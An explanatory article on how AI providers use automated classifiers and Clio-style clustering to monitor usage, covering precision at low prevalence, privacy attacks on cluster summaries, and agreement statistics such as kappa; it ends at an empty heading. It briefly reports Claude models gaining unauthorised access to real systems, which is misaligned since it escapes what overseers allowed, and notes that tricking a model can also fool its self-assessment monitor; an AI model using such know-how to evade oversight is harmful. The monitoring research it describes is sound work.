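# Disagreement among automated classifiers that monitor real-world AI use

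## What AI providers count, and how a classifier can be wrong

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, monitor how people use their products, mostly with automated classifiers, which assign a label or score to a message, conversation or account. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares a classifier to the spam filter in an email inbox. Providers use these labels to block some replies and close some accounts. They also add up the labels and publish the totals as measures of how common misuse or distress is. But two classifiers can label the same conversations differently, and when the thing being counted is rare, a small difference between them can change the published figure severalfold.

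People do little of the labelling. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for summarising usage, gives three reasons: users tell these systems private things about themselves and their employers, reading conversations all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and users send millions of messages daily, far more than any team could read. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025). Some business customers do not let the provider keep their conversations. For them, Anthropic has a system in public beta that flags misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

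Providers use these tools to look for different things. One is misuse by users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that its operators designed to defraud people. Another is harm to users, as when someone who may be psychotic or suicidal confides in a chatbot. That person has broken no rule, and the provider wants to know mainly so that the model responds well. A third is misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In these cases the label describes what the model did, regardless of what the user intended.

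### Three uses of a label

A provider can use a label to block a reply as the model makes it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks all the text and images a user supplies, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks either one if it violates policy. A provider can also steer a reply instead of blocking it. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides Claude's behaviour. All of this happens while the user waits, and no person steps in to correct a mistaken flag on an innocent request.

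The second use is choosing cases for human review. A flag only puts a conversation in a queue, and a reviewer then decides what it is. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, experts at OpenAI review suspected child abuse only after a classifier has flagged something. A mistaken flag therefore takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a case the classifier misses will probably never reach a reviewer. Review can have serious consequences. OpenAI bans accounts and reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that runs the national reporting line. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

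ROOST, which makes free safety software, warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) against reading a number like that as a measure of how much abuse there is. Reports may rise simply because more organisations acquire better detection tools.

A third use is estimating how common something is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, around 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such an estimate can be right even when many individual labels are wrong. If a classifier misses 500 cases and wrongly flags 500 others, the total is still correct, though the same classifier would be a poor basis for banning anyone. But nothing makes the two kinds of error balance, and when cases are rare they usually don't. OpenAI cautioned that small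 differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers it reports.

### The kinds of classifier and what they label

The most basic classifier is a word list. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, which advises developers on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), includes blocking or refusing requests based on keywords or web addresses. A word list is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged something, but it cannot distinguish a threat from a line in a crime novel. A related technique, hash matching, compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It is good at finding copies, but as ROOST notes, newly created material has no fingerprint on file, so platforms also need classifiers.

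Another kind of classifier is a model that developers train for the task, often a small one. It learns a category from examples and usually returns a score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that accepts text and images and returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Because a small model takes little compute to run, it can also screen conversations for a classifier that needs more. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such an arrangement, in which a lightweight classifier handles the vast majority of conversations and escalates the doubtful ones. Anthropic reduced the compute further with probes, small classifiers that take as input the internal states the main model has already computed while processing the request.

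A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions about what to look for. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents models for this purpose, which classify content against a policy the user supplies. Users can change what the classifier counts by rewriting the policy, without new training. This can make figures hard to compare over time, because editing one sentence of the policy can change the count even when people's use of the AI has not changed.

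The newest kind of classifier is a model that assesses its own conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each response, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens. The assessments also improve as the model does. A user who has tricked the model into helping may also have tricked the assessor, since they are the same model, which is a reason to run other classifiers alongside it, as Anthropic does.

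Each of these systems has to label some unit, such as a message, a conversation or an account. A single message is often too small, because someone can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. A whole conversation gives more context, but some misuse shows only across an account. To detect it, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This might reveal an automated influence operation even when no single post would.

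The choice of unit also changes the result. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. If one of a user's hundred messages explicitly indicates suicidal intent, the user counts fully toward the first figure, but only one of the hundred messages counts toward the second. Only the message figure includes implicit indicators. Because of these differences, the ratio of the two figures is not informative about suicidal users.

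### A million conversations

Suppose a provider has one million conversations, and 1,000 of them violate a policy. The prevalence, the share of conversations that violate the policy, is 0.1%. The provider runs a classifier that flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the other conversations.

| | Truly violates | Does not violate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
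| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (989,010 of 999,000, or 99%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, which is the remaining 1%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases (900 of 10,890, or about 8%).

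Eleven out of twelve flags from the classifier in the table are wrong, because innocent conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1. At that ratio, 1% of the innocent conversations is more than 90% of the violations. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The classifier in the table is 99.0% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

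A classifier's precision therefore depends on the traffic it meets as well as on the classifier itself. If the developer tests the same classifier on 2,000 conversations, half of them violations, it will flag 900 violations and 10 innocent conversations, and its precision will be 99%. OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier in November 2026, and ROOST praises its documentation for explaining why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists varied results from early users of that classifier. At one company, fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a reviewer may confirm a violation without banning anyone,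 and fal's figure covers only the flags with high scores.

A classifier that produces scores flags messages that score above a threshold. It would flag a message that scores 0.6 for harassment if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold flags more true cases but also more harmless messages, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Raising it does the reverse. A provider can therefore get very different counts from the same classifier by changing the threshold. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

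Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce false flags without missing more cases. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision. For the classifier in the table to improve that much, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.5%, which would remove some 5,200 false flags.

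The table gives one sensitivity for all violations, but a real classifier's sensitivity usually varies among them. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight results OpenAI published by demographic group. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The overall sensitivity also depends on who appears in the images, so a figure measured on one platform may not hold on another.

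### Where the true answers come from

Every figure in the table depends on knowing which conversations truly violate the policy, which the example takes as given. In practice, the developer needs a reference label for each conversation, which is treated as correct and may come from a person, a panel or a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger prompted classifier. On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier's flags, not sensitivity to true violations. Where the stronger classifier is wrong, a correct self-assessment counts as an error. This could happen in practice, since Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods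 had not identified.

A provider that monitors live traffic usually has no reference labels. It can see only the right-hand column of the table above: 10,890 conversations flagged and 989,110 not. If it runs a second classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% over the same million conversations, that classifier flags 800 violations and 999 innocent conversations. The total is 1,799, about a sixth as many as the first classifier flagged. If the two make their mistakes independently, only about 730 conversations are flagged by both, and more than a thousand are flagged by the second alone. A statistic such as Cohen's kappa can measure how far the two classifiers agree beyond chance, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. The true number of violations is 1,000, but the provider can't know that because no one has read the conversations.

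## How conversations become statistics without anyone reading them

Providers pass conversations through a chain of models and show people only the totals, which lets them publish statistics about conversations no one has read. The best-documented chain is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 and Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio groups similar conversations and then describes each group, so an analyst can discover uses that nobody had thought to look for. Most monitoring classifiers detect only what a person has defined beforehand. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

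### From a conversation to a cluster

The pipeline starts with a random sample, which Anthropic can draw in two ways. It can sample conversations, which gives each one the same chance of being picked regardless of length. Or it can sample Claude's replies and keep the conversation each came from, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method for their general picture of Claude's use and the second to compare languages. If long conversations go wrong more often than short ones, the second method will turn up more problems in the same traffic.

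A screener can then narrow the sample. Before the 2024 American elections, a small Claude model labeled each conversation by whether it related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. A conversation that the screener wrongly rejects never reaches the later stages.

Next, the pipeline answers a fixed set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. A simple program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation has. Others, such as what the user asked for, need a model. For an open-ended facet, the model writes at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. The model may miss sarcasm, misread slang or invent a detail. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. A user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing,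 but the model's summary described a clip about digital marketing. The error was harmless, but the later stages work from the summary and can't correct it.

Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, with k chosen by the analyst. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, however badly it fits. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum more than separate clumps, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary, and an unusual topic may not get its own group. A conversation about several topics also counts under only one. Anthropic estimates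 in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that such conversations made up roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations as of May 2026.

A larger model then names and describes each cluster, using 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. If the cluster holds 5,000 conversations, the description is based on 1% of them. The pipeline also groups clusters into broader ones, which loses more detail. In Tamkin and colleagues' examples, a question about reducing the load on a graphics chip and a question about metaphysics are both placed under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

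The last two stages protect privacy. The pipeline first drops or merges any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A prompted classifier, the privacy auditor, then rates each remaining cluster's description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies no one), and the pipeline removes clusters that score below 3. The size limits remove rare behaviour almost by design. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the audit, and lets a few authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. The published statistics therefore come from a version of Clio that misses more rare misuse than the one Anthropic's investigators use.

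### What the accuracy tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues had people read 200 real conversations to test the summaries. Half were chosen at random, and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The reviewers judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several requests, where the model tended to keep the more harmful request and omit others. Such errors all make the traffic look more harmful than it is, so they don't cancel out. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

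Each of these checks tested a single stage. To test the stages together, Tamkin and colleagues needed conversations whose topics they already knew, so they had Claude write 19,476 of them on 20 topics in 15 languages. The pipeline assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing, and its accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set, covering 18 troubling subjects such as drug manufacture and academic cheating, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which may have worsened both the test conversations and the pipeline's sorting of them. Some of the 18 subjects also overlapped.

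The test was easier than real use in at least two ways. The researchers gave the pipeline the correct list of topics for the final sorting, so the 94% doesn't measure how well it invents categories. Also, none of the topics was rare, and the average one made up a twentieth of the data. A pipeline can sort topics of that size well and still badly miscount something that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

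The accuracy figures also apply only to topics. Anthropic warns that the 2024 tests did not cover facets in which Claude judges the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy for them. Judgements about whether the assistant pushed back or the user was frustrated go through the same pipeline, and the resulting tables look just as reliable.

Tamkin and colleagues did test one facet that required more judgment, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning a conversation is. On the same 200 conversations, the model's scores and the human reviewers' had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. That supports using the scores to decide which conversations or clusters to examine first, and the researchers used them to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. But it doesn't support counting how many conversations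 score 4 or more, because a model could score nearly all of them too high and still get the order right.

### Outside researchers use the pipeline

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Its partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The two universities studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers received descriptions and tallies of clusters but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in what they published. Its staff checked all open-ended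 clusters before handing them over, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study.

Small changes in the wording of a facet can change the answers a lot. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks (Anthropic, 2026). The pilot's outside researchers couldn't do the same, because every new round of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.

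But WildChat conversations lean more towards casual and creative use than Claude traffic does, and Tamkin and colleagues had found that many of them ask for prompts to feed to an image generator. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude traffic. For example, it might be clear who is directing the work when someone is writing a story, but much less clear when someone pastes in an error message. A facet can also force Claude to give an answer about every conversation, even when the conversation offers no basis for one. Anthropic removed one facet from Oxford's results because it "strongly suspected" that a misphrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

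The first full paper from the pilot, Stanford's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), reports that people led the work in 72% of conversations and that 56% of assessable conversations involved consequential tasks, those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Anthropic announced the second result as over half of Claude conversations, without the word "assessable". Both statements hold only if Claude could assess more than about 89% of conversations. Otherwise, the conversations it found to be consequential would make up less than half of the total.

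METR's study relies on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. To check these estimates, METR had Claude make the same kind of estimate for tasks from an earlier study, in which developers' actual times were known. The estimates correlated with the actual times, but they could still all be too long by the same factor, which would exaggerate the time AI saves. This would matter less for METR's comparison of older and newer models, because the same exaggeration would apply to both.

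### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist analyzed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. The researchers did not read users' messages. An internal tool first removed identifying details, then five prompted classifiers chose labels from fixed lists. The researchers published only results that combined at least 100 users.

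One classifier labelled each message as work-related or not, and another assigned it one of 24 topics. A third sorted messages into Asking (49%), Doing (40%) and Expressing (11%), where Doing means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or a program. Each classifier labelled a single message but was also given the ten before it. This was a compromise between labelling messages in isolation and labelling whole conversations, since some people use one ongoing conversation for many subjects.

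Fixed categories are better for counting than clusters are. If Anthropic runs its pipeline twice on the same conversations, it gets different clusters each time, so a cluster that seems to have grown may only reflect a different grouping. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains. But a fixed list can't reveal a use that nobody put on it.

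Even with fixed categories, the statistics depend on the unit counted, as they did in OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified messages, but they wrote in their abstract that the three most common topics account for nearly 80% of conversations.

A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied OpenAI's published categories to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It labelled each user message as Asking, Doing or Expressing, using the previous five turns as context, then gave the whole conversation its most common label. A conversation with six questions and five requests for a draft would count as one Asking conversation, whereas OpenAI's method would count six Asking messages and five Doing messages. The two studies can therefore report different shares for each category even if every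 label in both is correct.

The 2026 study could check its classifiers against human labels for the donated conversations themselves. OpenAI's researchers couldn't read ChatGPT messages, so they compared their classifiers with human judgments of WildChat messages. Some of the pilot's questions had worked on WildChat but then gave misleading results on Claude traffic. There is no evidence that OpenAI's classifiers failed in this way on ChatGPT messages, but a test on WildChat could not have revealed such a failure.

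### The dispute over privacy

Researchers disagree about whether these pipelines protect users as well as their makers believe. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider submits conversations designed to be grouped with a particular person's and to make the published description reveal that person's private details. The researchers tested it on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, compared with 22% for guesses based on the same knowledge. The attack's high-confidence answers were almost always right. It worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was large.

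Annamalai and colleagues ran the privacy auditor on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score, 5 out of 5. Yet in Tamkin and colleagues' tests, the auditor had been right about 98% of 1,237 examples. The private details in those examples included names, addresses and financial information, whereas the attack exposed combinations of age, gender and symptoms, each of which looks harmless alone. The auditor is itself a classifier, and its 98% accuracy applies only to the kind of leak in its test set.

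Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and listed protections it was exploring. Later, Anthropic gave the pilot's clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's wording.

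Annamalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, because the Imperial team examined finished clusters and nobody had planted conversations in the traffic beforehand. Anthropic argues that planting them would be hard, since it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and then both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations.

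Random sampling protects a particular person better than this exchange suggests. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the dataset. If a real study samples one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation will usually be missing, no matter how many others the attacker plants. Sampling gives less protection against an attacker who wants private details about anyone, not a particular person.

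Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, mainly so that a tool's wording can appear only if a great many people use the tool. A higher minimum would also force an attacker to plant more conversations, but it would remove more of the rare behaviour that safety researchers want to count. A behaviour found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum were 50 conversations, the example Annamalai and colleagues use, that behaviour could not form its own cluster even if the pipeline grouped every case correctly.

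Differential privacy instead adds randomness to guarantee mathematically that the published results depend very little on any one conversation. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania, a system similar to Clio that uses differential privacy. At the stronger of two privacy settings, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were right, compared with 100% on Clio. At the weaker setting, between 58% and 100% were right. Both settings protect less than specialists would normally want. The randomness also makes the results less useful. Urania covers fewer of the topics in the data, and it can name a disease that no conversation in the cluster mentions.

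### Checking labels that no one can look up

Anthropic says that errors caused by badly worded questions "are hard to catch" because no one can read the conversations. If two versions of a question about user frustration gave 4% and 7% for the same sample, Anthropic, like the provider with two disagreeing classifiers, could count the conversations that received different answers but couldn't tell which version was right. If the two versions ran on separate samples, it couldn't count the disagreements either.

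Surveys offer a limited check on classifiers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study, ran classifiers over conversations without human review. It also surveyed users through a pop-up and linked heavy users' answers to the classifier results for their conversations. This can show whether users with many flags describe themselves differently from users with few, but not which flags are mistaken.

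Reading a small sample is more informative, and Anthropic allows a few employees to do so for limited purposes such as enforcing its rules. The 200 conversations in the 2024 tests were enough to check summaries of ordinary topics, but a random sample of that size would probably contain no cases of a violation that occurs once in a thousand conversations. For concerning examples, Tamkin and colleagues used 100 conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged, which leaves out any that those tools missed.

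Researchers can read donated conversations because the people who own them have agreed to it. But donors choose what to share, and someone who has used a chatbot to plan a fraud is unlikely to donate the transcript.

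## How agreement between labellers is measured

When the harm that two classifiers monitor for is rare, two widely used measures of their agreement can come out at 0.98 and 0.07. Statisticians have argued for decades about which measure is misleading.

### From percent agreement to Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million conversations are violations, and a classifier, A, flags 90% of the violations and 1% of everything else. Suppose a second classifier, B, has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of A's. Both would then flag the same 810 violations (90% of 90%) and about 100 of the same non-violating conversations (1% of 1% of 999,000).

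| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 910 | 9,980 | 10,890 |
| A does not flag | 9,980 | 979,130 | 989,110 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

A and B agree on 980,040 conversations, or 98.0%, which is close to the lowest agreement possible given how few conversations each one flags. If they had never flagged the same conversation, they would have disagreed on only 21,780 and still agreed on 97.8%. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with A on 98.9%, which is more than B does. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes a similar case, in which an observer who always answers "No" appears to agree with a colleague who often answers "No".

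Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to deal with this problem. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two labellers would reach by chance if each kept its own flag rate but ignored what the other did:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = (A's flag rate × B's flag rate) + (A's non-flag rate × B's non-flag rate)

A and B each flag 1.089% of conversations. By chance they would both flag 0.01089 × 0.01089 = 0.00012 of them and both leave 0.98911 × 0.98911 = 0.97834 unflagged, so chance agreement is 0.97846. Then

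kappa = (0.98004 − 0.97846) / (1 − 0.97846) = 0.00158 / 0.02154 ≈ 0.07

Chance alone would produce 978,457 agreements, so at most 21,543 more are possible. The classifiers produce 1,583 of these additional agreements, or about 7%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

### What the other coefficients change

Most alternatives to Cohen's kappa keep its formula but change how chance agreement is calculated. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two labellers and calculates chance agreement from how often they use each label overall, instead of from each labeller's own rates. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, which helps when each reviewer has read only part of a sample.

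Gwet's AC1 departs further from Cohen's method. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a labeller is certain about some items and labels the rest at random, with even odds, so only the random labels can produce chance agreement. Nobody can observe which items were labelled at random, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are split, reasoning that a labeller who flags nearly everything or nearly nothing is probably not guessing much. With an average flag rate of f, chance agreement is 2 × f × (1 − f). For A and B that is only 0.022, and AC1 is 0.98.

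Severity scales need a statistic that counts larger disagreements more heavily, such as weighted kappa, because confusing "none" with "severe" is a larger error than confusing "none" with "mild". With linear weights, an error of three levels counts three times as much as an error of one level, and with quadratic weights it counts nine times as much. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa is the appropriate statistic for ordered scales and that it needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of levels.

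A looser measure counts two ratings as agreeing if they are at most one level apart. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to rate whether conversations with Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Over 95% of the ratings in their validation set were within one level of a human's. But on this scale, a labeller that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues estimate that severe potential for distorting beliefs occurs in 0.076% of conversations, so this labeller would score over 99.9% on ordinary traffic. Their validation set was a harder test because they chose its conversations to cover the range of predicted severity. The measure still counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, however, even though a published count of severe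 cases depends on distinguishing them.

### Is a low kappa for rare harms a paradox?

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. In the first, which the example showed, labellers agree on almost everything but kappa is close to zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two pairs of raters, where each pair agrees on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair that says "yes" about half the time and 0.32 for the pair that says "yes" in nearly every case.

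Kappa can be low even when two examiners agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

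Gwet argues from results like these that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Some AI researchers agree. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares human and machine judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search, and reports Gwet's AC1 as its main measure because kappa "collapses under class imbalance".

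The opposing view is that a low kappa is correct in these cases. In Gwet's example, all 118 agreements are on "yes". One rater said "no" to two people and the other to five different people. If the purpose was to find the people who lack the trait, the raters did not agree on any of them, and a coefficient near zero describes that well.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, note that AC1's "chance agreement" term equals the expected disagreement between two independent raters with the same flag rate. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more lopsided, when high agreement is easiest to get. Two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of cases must agree on at least 80% of them, and at that minimum AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the running example, two classifiers that each flagged 1.089% of conversations at random would have an AC1 of 0.978.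 A and B, which do detect violations, have an AC1 of 0.980, so AC1 barely distinguishes them from the random pair and is no use for monitoring rare misuse.

Gwet's model, which assumes that labellers guess at random on hard cases, also fits classifiers poorly. Classifier A's false flags instead come from a small error rate on many innocent conversations.

If the number of conversations that neither classifier flags grows while the numbers flagged by one or both stay fixed, kappa approaches the share of flags on which the two agree. For A and B, that share is 8.4% and kappa is 7.3%. A low kappa for a rare harm therefore mostly means that the flags hardly overlap, which further supports kappa's defenders.

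Kappa is small in the running example because false flags outnumber true ones by eleven to one, and false flags from independent errors rarely coincide. Rarity alone does not make kappa small. If A and B wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and still caught 90% of violations, their kappa at the same 0.1% prevalence would be about 0.81. Similarly, nearly all the dogs' right eyes in Kowalska and colleagues' study passed too, but the examiners disagreed about only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91.

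Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is harder to defend. When two pairs of labellers have the same percent agreement, kappa tends to be higher for the pair whose flag rates differ. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) gives the mathematics. Suppose A and B again share 910 flags and disagree on 19,960 conversations, but now all 19,960 are flagged by A alone. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08, even though the two published counts are no longer equal. A's is now 20,870 and B's is 910, a 23-fold difference.

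### Measuring the overlap of flags

In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both labellers. For A and B that is 1,820 / 21,780, or 8.4%. The same calculation for unflagged conversations gives a negative agreement of 99.0%. Reporting the two separately makes it clear that the overall agreement of 98.0% comes almost entirely from conversations that neither labeller flagged.

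The Jaccard overlap, a closely related measure, is the number of items both labellers flag divided by the number at least one flags. A and B both flag 910 of the 20,870 items flagged by at least one of them, an overlap of 4.4%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports the Jaccard overlap alongside kappa for two detectors of hostile messages. For rare harms, either measure of overlap is usually easier to use than kappa because it covers only the conversations that someone may act on and requires no assumptions about chance agreement. A provider that keeps only flagged conversations can still calculate it.

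The same calculation works for a single category in a longer list. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify how four chatbots responded to users who described manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour. The two classifiers agreed on 88.7% of responses, with a kappa of 0.574. Most responses challenged the user, and the classifiers usually agreed about those. But GPT-4o labelled 39 responses "ambivalent" and Claude labelled 116. Both gave that label to only 35 responses, which is 29% of the 120 that received it from at least one classifier. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa for each category because an overall coefficient can hide poor agreement in one of them.

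When one labeller flags far more conversations than the other, their Jaccard overlap is low even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The stricter classifier from the first section flags 1,799 conversations, and A flags about 730 of them. Their Jaccard overlap is 6%, and it could not have exceeded 17% even if A had flagged all 1,799. Giving the overlap in both directions is more informative. A flags 41% of the stricter classifier's cases, and the stricter classifier flags 7% of A's. The difference in totals also limits kappa, so Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting the highest kappa that the two totals allow. For this pair the highest possible kappa is 0.28, and the actual kappa is 0.11.

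### Agreement without accuracy

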